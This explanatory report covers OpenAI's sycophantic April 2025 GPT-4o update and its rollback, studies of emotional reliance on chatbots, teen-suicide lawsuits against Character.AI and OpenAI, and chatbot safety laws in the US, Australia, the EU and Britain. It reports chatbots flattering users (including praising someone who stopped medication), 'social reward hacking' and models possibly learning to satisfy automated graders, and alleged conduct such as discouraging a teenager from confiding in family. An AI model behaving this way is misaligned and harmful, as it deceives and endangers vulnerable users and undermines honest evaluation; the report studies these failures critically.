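### The decision to launch

Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told The New York Times that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says that no hands-on tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees recalled that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries place this before the launch. If that timing is right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's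 account suggests.

OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against sycophantic behavior, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. A maker of medical devices, by contrast, has to verify that a design meets each written requirement. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials at US agencies, lists two public sets of test questions that OpenAI could have used.

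OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores and happy users against the unease of a few experts. It launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison joked that OpenAI's description of vibe checks was more evidence that the AI industry runs on "vibes", but in this case the checks were right and OpenAI overruled them. In its account, OpenAI doesn't name the person who made the decision, and Georgetown Law lists this among its open questions.

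The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that it improved "both intelligence and personality". Users soon began posting examples of its replies. ChatGPT told one user that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential". Another user reported telling it that they had stopped their medication and could hear radio signals through the walls. It replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

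OpenAI watched the early results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, the company quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

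### What OpenAI already knew about emotional reliance

Five weeks before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of people who use ChatGPT for emotional support or company. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) summarises both.

For the first study, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used 25 automatic classifiers to check more than three million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection or the use of pet names, so that no person had to read them. They concentrated on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random group with people who were among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day. They also collected 4,076 survey replies.

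Most people showed few of these signs. Even among roughly 6,000 heavy users, the majority almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. This group would barely affect an average over all users.

The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial that 981 of 2,539 recruits completed. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to nine groups of about 109 people, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

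People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and more compulsive use. The link was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. The trial can't show that heavy use caused any of this, because participants chose how long to talk and unhappy people may talk more. The evidence for the effects of the voices is stronger, because the trial assigned them at random. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage shrank with longer daily use.

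The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT is good or bad for people overall. Use was also light. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT and the heaviest user less than 28, so the results don't show much about the effects on someone who talks to it for five hours a night.

Even with these limits, the research was relevant to the April decision. HH had succeeded in the A/B test partly by bringing people back more often, and in both studies very heavy use went together with signs of dependence. A reviewer who knew this would have wanted to find out who was coming back, and for what. Phang and colleagues had also warned of "social reward hacking", in which a chatbot may use sycophancy or mirroring to get better ratings from users. OpenAI found much the same behavior in its own product a month later.

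OpenAI's explanation is that its work on mirroring and emotional reliance had not yet become part of the deployment process. Five weeks is a short time to turn a study into a launch test. The trial measured people over a month, but a launch test has to score a model within days. The researchers also considered their classifiers useful for describing overall patterns but imprecise about single conversations. Priorities also mattered. OpenAI wrote that advice on deeply personal matters had not been a primary focus. Its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress in conversations.

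Still, OpenAI could probably have run the classifiers on conversations from the A/B test. Some of the classifiers recorded how the chatbot behaved towards the user, which the thumbs-up count did not, although they would not have measured sycophancy directly.

### What OpenAI promised

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised these main changes:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as launch-blocking. It would stop a launch on the strength of indirect measurements or expert opinion, even when A/B results looked good.
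- Spot checks would count for more in the final decision.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, and improve its offline evaluations, its A/B tests and its checks against the Model Spec.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise matters most because it settles in advance what happens when expert judgment conflicts with the metrics. The others mainly give whoever decides better information.

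### Whether the changes followed

OpenAI had a sycophancy test within about three months. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the model on 7 August, gives the latest GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so part of the gain could come from the model learning to satisfy the scoring system. The early A/B results are more convincing. In a random sample of real answers, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

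Tests for emotional reliance took longer, and OpenAI was still working on a reliable benchmark when it released GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, reports that only 50.7% of the August model's answers were acceptable when the company later ran a new test, compared with 97.6% after an update on 3 October. OpenAI built the test from cases that its models had handled badly, so the result does not mean that the August model failed half of all such conversations in real use. But three months after promising to take behaviour more seriously, OpenAI had launched a model with a weakness that its review could not measure. In October, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

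OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the next release, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October version on the new test for emotional reliance. Measurements from the A/B test also suggested a decline, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it was investigating.

The decision was defensible because the decline was small and uncertain and the model still did better than the August model. It also means a measured decline in behaviour does not by itself stop a launch. OpenAI has a test that the April review lacked, but it doesn't say in the addendum how bad a result would have to be to block a release. Willison complained that the addendum gives "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain.

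OpenAI was also still under commercial pressure. In October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report no connection between this memo and the GPT-5.1 decision, but the goal relied on the same kind of measure that had made HH look like a success.

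OpenAI improved its tests further before launching GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. It introduced simulated users who respond to what the model says over a long conversation, which can reveal problems that a fixed script misses. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card showed the model doing worse than its predecessors on sexual content and self-harm. But when OpenAI tried the model with real users, it saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm.

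OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) describes a similar pattern for emotional reliance. Simulated conversations showed a decline that was not statistically significant, while online experiments showed none. OpenAI said it would look into the disparity. In 2025 the company had relied on users' satisfaction in the A/B test, but it now also searched A/B tests for harmful answers. This makes the online results better evidence than they were, though a small A/B test still provides little evidence about rare harms.

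Neither the GPT-5.1 addendum nor the GPT-5.5 Instant card includes a sycophancy score, so outsiders can't use them to tell whether the August 2025 improvement lasted. OpenAI's September *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results than the previous model on emotional reliance among users under 18. It also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before OpenAI's staff use it. OpenAI introduced that evaluation for a model with dangerous hacking abilities, so it is not evidence that excessive flattery would stop a launch.

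Outside tests have had mixed results. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared how ten models answered people describing conflicts at work or in their private lives. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, GPT-5.4 ranked around the middle, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most sycophantic. Many of the models were more sycophantic about private conflicts than about work. GPT-5.4 had no Instant version, so the comparison is weak evidence about the Instant models discussed above. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes.

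OpenAI clearly kept its promise to build better tests. It also now publishes known weaknesses for smaller updates such as GPT-5.1. There is much less evidence that it kept its promise to block launches, because the public record of these releases includes no case where OpenAI stopped one over a model's personality. It could have done so privately, since a company has little reason to announce a product it didn't release.

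### The case for the quick rollback

One could argue that the episode shows iterative deployment working. OpenAI noticed the fault within three days of starting the release, reduced it the same night and removed the update two days later. Few industries can recall a product from hundreds of millions of people so quickly. OpenAI argues that real use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone.

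The speed was an achievement, and it limited the harm. But the argument is strongest for problems that nobody could have found earlier, and OpenAI's testers had noticed this one before launch. A week of testing with volunteers, like the alpha phase OpenAI later proposed, might have settled the disagreement while exposing far fewer people.

The rollback also removed less of the problem than it seemed to. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was itself sycophantic. Altman acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. The company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It adjusted GG's system prompt, but OpenAI later wrote that such instructions affect a model's answers less than further training does.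 GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

Earlier versions had shown signs of trouble too. In March, Altman and other executives received a wave of odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. It is hard to say how many of these crises a less flattering model would have prevented, and many of them can't be due to HH, which was available for only a few days.

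People shared examples of HH's flattery for fun, as they had with Google's advice to put glue on pizza. The mockery helped in a sense, because OpenAI might otherwise have taken even longer to start measuring sycophancy. GG's flattery was less conspicuous, so it drew much less public complaint, and GG stayed in place for a month under the same monitoring that caught HH in a weekend.

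## Deaths, lawsuits and laws on how chatbots are designed, 2024 to 2026

Some parents read their child's conversations with a chatbot only after the child had died. Since 2024, bereaved families and US states have argued in court that the design of chatbots causes serious harm, and lawmakers have begun to require particular features.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, which had just rehired the founders. She alleged that he died as a result of long, deeply intimate conversations with the service's chatbots (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

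US law strongly protects speech, and product liability law traditionally covers objects such as ladders and cars rather than the ideas in a book. Garcia's lawyers therefore focused on how the company had built the app. They complained, for example, that the app did not check users' ages. In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also objected to a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

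Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that its chatbot is software and not a tangible good. Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025. A commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore treated the app as a product, but only for claims about its design. The law firm Winston & Strawn points out that the ruling does not extend to ideas or expressions within the app.

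The line between design and expression is hard to draw for a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly design, and a single remark about suicide looks like expression. But if a company trains a character to insist that it is human, users see that design decision only in what the character says.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the claims, but the judge was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output is speech. The company sought an immediate appeal, arguing that its users have a right to receive information from AI, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). Google stayed in the case because Garcia had alleged that it took a substantial part in building its models into the app. Google told Law360 that it did not create, design or manage the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over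 Teen's Suicide*).

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. The ruling therefore did not establish what caused Setzer's death, and it does not bind other courts. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that such early victories may give plaintiffs false hope, though he also thought these cases might eventually destroy the AI industry.

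In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury heard the evidence and other companies did not learn which age check or filter would have been good enough.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes seven claims, four of which concern defective design or a failure to warn.

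Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* sets out the family's allegations, but the organisation advised their lawyers, so this is one side's account. It says ChatGPT began as a homework helper, came to mention suicide six times as often as Adam did, and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Flags for self-harm on his account increased tenfold, but ChatGPT did not disengage. According to Fortune (2025), the family alleges that OpenAI put engagement ahead of his safety. Their lawyer also wants a jury to consider whether OpenAI rushed the model to market, which would make GPT-4o's one-week safety tests relevant to the case.

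OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing that November, it said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports both points. Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI has also argued that Adam misused the product and that the company's terms limit its liability.

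The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. ChatGPT could have recommended a crisis line 100 times and continued the conversation each time, and the family says the defect was that it continued. The misuse argument has a weakness, because makers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee, and a company can easily foresee that a 16-year-old will use a chatbot without asking a parent. The argument about earlier suicidal thoughts is stronger, because the family has to show that the design contributed to the death, and the design's effect is hard to separate from everything else in a person's life.

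Two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit over a murder and suicide to proceed alongside a related state case. That decision, listed in Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025), was about whether the federal case should wait, and the judge made no finding about ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

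### Design defect, safer alternative and failure to warn

Under strict liability, a plaintiff has to prove that a product was defective and caused an injury, but not that its maker was careless. The details differ between states. California has two tests for a design defect. A design fails the first if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

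Garcia alleged that the app lacked an age check. Under the first test, a jury would ask whether an ordinary parent expects that an app open to 14-year-olds would have sexual conversations with them, as she said it did. Under the second, the jury would weigh the danger to children against the benefits of letting people join without proving their age, such as convenience and privacy.

Plaintiffs usually also point to a safer alternative design, and many states require them to. These states follow a widely used legal definition, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. In Raine's case, one alternative would be a system that ends a conversation, or passes it to a trained person, when signs of danger accumulate.

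OpenAI could answer that ending conversations at the first flag would also do harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,500 of every million conversations involve a real risk of suicide, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 1,350 conversations correctly and 9,985 by mistake, so about 88% of the people it cut off would not be at risk. Some of those who were at risk might take the sudden silence as a rejection. A single flag is therefore a poor reason to end a conversation, but this argument is much weaker when a company's system has flagged the same teenager repeatedly for months.

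The comparison with an alternative also affects how a company thinks about repairs. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and described planned improvements. Federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, because that might discourage repairs. California's courts allow it in strict liability cases, reasoning that a company selling to millions of people will fix a dangerous product anyway to avoid further claims.

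Failure to warn is a separate claim, because even a well-designed product can have dangers that users need to know about. It is one of ten counts in the case Florida brought against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, along with design defect, negligence and misrepresentation, according to PPC Land. Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a summary by the privacy group EPIC. Florida has yet to prove these allegations.

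The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by disputing what OpenAI tells parents about its parental controls. Attorney General James Uthmeier has said that the child, not the parent, decides whether any protections are in place. When OpenAI introduced the controls in September 2025, a teenager could disconnect from a parent's account, and the parent would be notified. A court considering failure to warn would ask whether parents understood this before relying on the controls, while one considering design defect would ask why the teenager could disconnect at all.

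Florida is suing OpenAI for civil penalties and a court order barring it from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Such an order could change the product more than a payment to one family would, because OpenAI would need a way to tell which users are under 13.

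### The features that state laws require

California did not wait for the courts to define a safe companion chatbot. Its law on them, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and has these main requirements:

- The operator must tell people that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise.
- It must have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service, and must publish the procedure. Without one, it may not offer the chatbot.
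- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
- It must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.
- From July 2027, it must report each year how often it referred users to crisis services.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This gives the rules some force, but they are modest. Two of them only require notices, and a user three hours into a conversation has probably already ignored the first. The duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor, so a company that never checks ages may have fewer duties to its youngest users. The crisis procedure is more substantial, because engineers have to build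 a system that recognises danger.

In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and on the same day vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. Newsom feared that the bill would amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. He was probably right, since no developer could promise that its chatbot would never encourage self-harm. A law that requires a safe result may leave companies no lawful way to offer the product. Lawmakers can instead require specific features, as SB 243 does, but companies can comply with those requirements without making the product safe.

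New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal users and a reminder every three hours that the companion is not human. Washington State's law, passed in 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, requires the reminder every hour for minors and prohibits manipulative ways of keeping them engaged, such as excessive praise. This prohibition comes close to making sycophancy towards minors illegal, and a company would need a test like OpenAI's to know whether it complies.

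State attorneys general have also pressed for safer chatbots without new laws. In December 2025, 42 of them urged more than a dozen technology companies to protect users against sycophantic and delusional answers (Bloomberg Law, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026). A month later, Kentucky sued Character Technologies in the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot.

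### What four companies told Australia's regulator

Lawsuits reveal how a company worked only if the case gets far enough for the lawyers to demand its documents. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can require companies to answer questions without a lawsuit. On 16 October 2025 it required answers from four companies with companion chatbots, covering July to September of that year. The table draws on eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

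| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsible for safety | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Models it red teamed | All | All | Some | Some |
| Models with no check of users' messages for self-harm | None | 22% | 50% | All |
| Sent users to help when they mentioned self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Change since then | Age checks, and no chat for under-18s | No free access in Australia | Promised more age checks | Blocked Australian users |

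None of the four had a robust way to check ages, relying instead on app store ratings or users' stated ages. eSafety did not verify the companies' accounts of their own practices. Chai, for instance, said that a separate model answered messages about self-harm and provided "resources and de-escalation", which is hard to reconcile with eSafety's finding that Chai did not direct users to help.

The number of safety staff roughly indicates how much safety work a company can do. Character.AI's 37 safety staff included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors, and 5 engineers who spent at least half their time on safety. Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm in the three months, while Nomi confirmed two. Character.AI had many more users, but a company without dedicated moderators is also less likely to find problems.

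Nomi had only seven employees, none of them assigned to safety, yet it said it had held back the release of models that failed red-teaming checks for self-harm. Chub AI also did some red teaming but changed nothing as a result.

eSafety also asked how often the companies' detection tools made mistakes. Chub AI didn't know, and Nomi had stopped recording the figures for some tools and never knew them for others. Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI gave no single error rate but said it measured how many harmful messages its filters caught and how many of their alarms were correct. Without such measurements, a company can say that it has a filter but not whether the filter works.

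The companies changed their services around this time, but not necessarily because of the notices. Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, two weeks before the formal notice, although eSafety links the decision to its dealings with the company. Before the block, Australians who looked for some of its companions saw a message that the law restricted the content and that they should "use a VPN", a service that hides a user's location. Chai ended free access by 8 March 2026, one day before new rules took effect. Requiring a subscription will keep out many children, but it does not verify users' ages.

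Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes have applied to chatbots since 9 March 2026. According to eSafety, a companion chatbot must offer crisis information and either prevent sexually explicit and similar content or check ages so that only adults can reach it. The codes and related standards require risk assessments and regular testing with documented results. A company that disobeys a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety asked for much the same work in its 2019 principles, but without a penalty.

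### Liability and risk assessment in Europe

A new EU Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product throughout the EU, whether the software runs on a phone or in a data centre, whereas Judge Conway's ruling on that question applied to only one case. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

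The directive also lets people claim for medically recognised damage to their mental health, as well as for physical injury. It keeps a maker responsible for defects caused by its own later updates or by its failure to supply a safety update. If a new model made the invented company's memory feature dangerous in its third year, the company could not defend itself by showing that the feature was safe at launch.

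The third change concerns evidence. A court can order a company to disclose relevant documents, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, if the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules would help families suing over a chatbot, because the company usually holds most of the evidence about how the product works.

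The directive does not require anyone to assess risks before a launch, and the EU's AI Act requires this only for some products. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to test them and reduce "systemic" risks. Systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring need a documented risk management process before they go on sale. An ordinary companion chatbot fits neither group, although a voice feature that infers a user's emotions from their tone might count as high-risk. Otherwise, the chatbot's main obligation is to disclose that it is an AI, and it may not use manipulative techniques or exploit a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm. A company can therefore release a new personality or memory setting on an existing model without any assessment under the AI Act, though data protection law may still require one.

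Britain's Online Safety Act comes closer to requiring that features pass a safety review before launch. Services it covers must assess the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, of content harmful to children. They must assess these risks again before significantly changing their design or operation, much as chemical plants review changes to their processes before making them. But Parliament wrote the act for social media and search. It covers sites where users share chatbots they create, such as Character.AI, and chatbots that search the web, but not a chatbot that only talks privately with one person and produces no pornography. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

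### AI toys under older safety rules

In the United States, children's toys, including those with a chatbot inside, must meet a mandatory safety standard on hazards such as small parts, sharp edges, flammability and toxic materials. Before a toy goes on sale, an independent laboratory tests it and the maker certifies the result, but nobody has to test what the chatbot says.

In November 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, published its conversations with several AI toys. Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy that ran on GPT-4o, told the testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual practices in detail. The safeguards weakened as conversations became longer, a problem OpenAI had acknowledged in its own chatbot in August. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear. About a week later FoloToy put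 the bear back on sale, saying it had completed a safety review.

A week-long review can lead to new filters, but it can't show how a three-year-old responds to a chatbot teddy bear over several months. From August 2030, the EU's new toy regulation will require makers to consider risks to children's mental health in the safety assessment they already do before selling a toy. In January 2026, California state senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, proposed a four-year ban on selling toys with companion chatbots while regulators develop rules.

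### Whether legal pressure improves design

Character.AI is the clearest example of a company changing its product in stages under legal pressure. After Garcia sued, it built a separate version for under-18s with stricter filters and fewer characters, and it later added reports for parents. It also notified teenagers when they had spent an hour on the service. These changes left open-ended chat available to under-18s. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November.

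Character.AI's ban on chat for minors counts as elimination in the hierarchy of controls if it really removes the feature. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation. But the Kentucky Attorney General argued that the ban was incomplete because minors could still use other features, such as interactive stories. The ban also depends on age checks. eSafety dates those checks, and the end of teenage chat in Australia, to early 2026.

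It is difficult to say which pressure led Character.AI to announce the ban. At the time, it faced several lawsuits, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and questions from eSafety, and a bill to ban AI companions for minors had just reached the US Senate. Fortune (2026) notes that the changes may also protect the company from further legal action. That motive doesn't make the ban any worse for minors, but a company trying to avoid legal action may focus on the harms its lawyers worry about and neglect less obvious ones, such as an adult who gradually stops seeing friends.

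Lawsuits can also make safety reviews less candid. A reviewer who writes "this could encourage a suicidal teenager" may be creating evidence for a future trial, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that the reviewer raise the concern by phone. The written assessment would then satisfy a regulator but be of little use to engineers. The European rule on withheld documents only partly counters this, because a company can't disclose a warning that nobody wrote down. A duty to keep test results, as in Australia's codes, is more useful because outsiders can ask to see them.

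Some companies withdraw from a country altogether. If a service has no safety staff and doesn't check what its chatbot produces, this may be the best available outcome for children there, but it doesn't make the product any safer elsewhere.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company mentioned legal and regulatory difficulties, but Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it blamed high development costs. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The lawsuits were therefore probably only part of the cause. In December an investment-backed company won the auction for the platform with a bid worth over $32 million. The bid still needs a judge's approval at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

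The sale has drawn attention back to an old design decision about how much of each conversation to keep. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general objected to an unrestricted transfer of chat histories from about 21 million US accounts, including more than two million belonging to minors. The company replies in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no under-18 accounts or their data will go to the buyer. But for most of its history, the company relied on users to report their own age, so some children's conversations may well be in accounts marked as adult.

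Rules aimed at companion apps also do not cover most of the conversations that worry regulators. In eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, only 8% had ever used a companion app, but 79% had used a companion app or a general assistant. Of those, 54% (about 43% of all the children surveyed) had used one for purposes such as getting health advice or talking about their feelings. Most of them were using a general assistant that was not marketed as a friend.

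## Outside experts in feature development, 2025 to 2026

People talk to general assistants such as ChatGPT about their health, their fears and their homework, but few of the engineers who build these products have trained as doctors, psychologists or teachers. Since 2025, OpenAI has consulted such specialists about several features. The specialists helped design some of these features and opposed at least one.

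### The council and the physicians

OpenAI began consulting researchers on wellbeing informally in 2025 and set up a formal council that October. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (OpenAI, 2025) lists members including David Bickham, who studies young people's use of social media at Boston Children's Hospital, and Robert Ross, a former paediatrician who ran a large health foundation. Their job is to advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI through regular check-ins and meetings. OpenAI added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It is fair that OpenAI should answer for its bad decisions, but this also means the council can't stop a launch.

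OpenAI's Global Physician Network is much larger than the council. In September 2025 it had more than 250 physicians, who together had practised in 60 countries, according to the company's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The physicians write and grade individual answers, while the council discusses how features should work.

OpenAI consulted some of the council's members early on the parental controls it introduced in September 2025. They advised on which controls to build first and how to notify parents, and OpenAI says their comments shaped the tone of the messages. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can set quiet hours when ChatGPT can't be used, turn off memory or voice, and receive an alert if OpenAI's system detects signs of acute distress. The alert is hard to design because sending it too easily may teach teenagers to hide what they feel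 and could endanger a teenager with a violent parent, while sending it too rarely leaves parents trusting a safeguard that doesn't work.

In July 2026 OpenAI added alerts for parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account over violent threats. It consulted Moonshot, a violence-prevention organisation, and others, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026).

Good advice about an alert helps only families who turn the alert on, which requires both the parent and the teenager to opt in. The teenager can later disconnect. Torney and Radesky argue in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, based on experience with social media, that such controls do little for most families, who find them confusing or never turn them on. Both work with the Youth AI Safety Institute, the testing arm of Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and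 technology for families.

### Clinicians and answers to people in distress

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) describes a larger project to improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress. OpenAI says more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors from the network took part. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult prompts, while others analysed the model's answers or rated answers from different versions. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, for example to someone who believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. It checked its definitions with outside experts, then used the guides to train and grade the model.

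OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people.

OpenAI measured the results in three ways:

| Subject | Bad answers according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test score, GPT-5 in August and October | OpenAI's estimate of bad answers in real use, compared with August |
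|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% fewer (677 answers) | 27%, then 92% | 65% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer (630 answers) | 77%, then 91% | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer (507 answers) | 50%, then 97% | About 80% fewer |

All three measures show a clear improvement, but the automated scores are the most favorable. On psychosis and mania, they imply that the share of bad answers fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction, while the clinicians found a 39% reduction. The two figures have different starting points, so they needn't match. But another AI model gave the automated scores, using the same guides that OpenAI had used in training, so part of the gain may come from learning to satisfy the grader, as with GPT-5's sycophancy score.

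The clinicians' ratings are therefore better evidence, although OpenAI chose the clinicians from the network that had helped with the training. OpenAI calls them independent but doesn't say whether they knew which model had written each answer.

The experts also often disagreed. Two experts gave the same verdict on an answer in 71% to 77% of cases. If half the answers were bad, two people guessing would agree 50% of the time, so the experts were only about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. A score of 97% on an automated test means that the model follows OpenAI's written definition of a good answer, not that 97% of its answers would satisfy every psychiatrist. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the disagreement, since a company could easily write "approved by experts" and leave it out.

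Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT and three rival chatbots soon afterwards. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide, but their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations like those teenagers actually have. OpenAI had estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. The two findings may measure different things. The long-conversation test OpenAI describes covered requests for instructions on self-harm or suicide, which are fairly easy to recognise, while the outside testers also scattered small hints over many messages.

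### Age prediction

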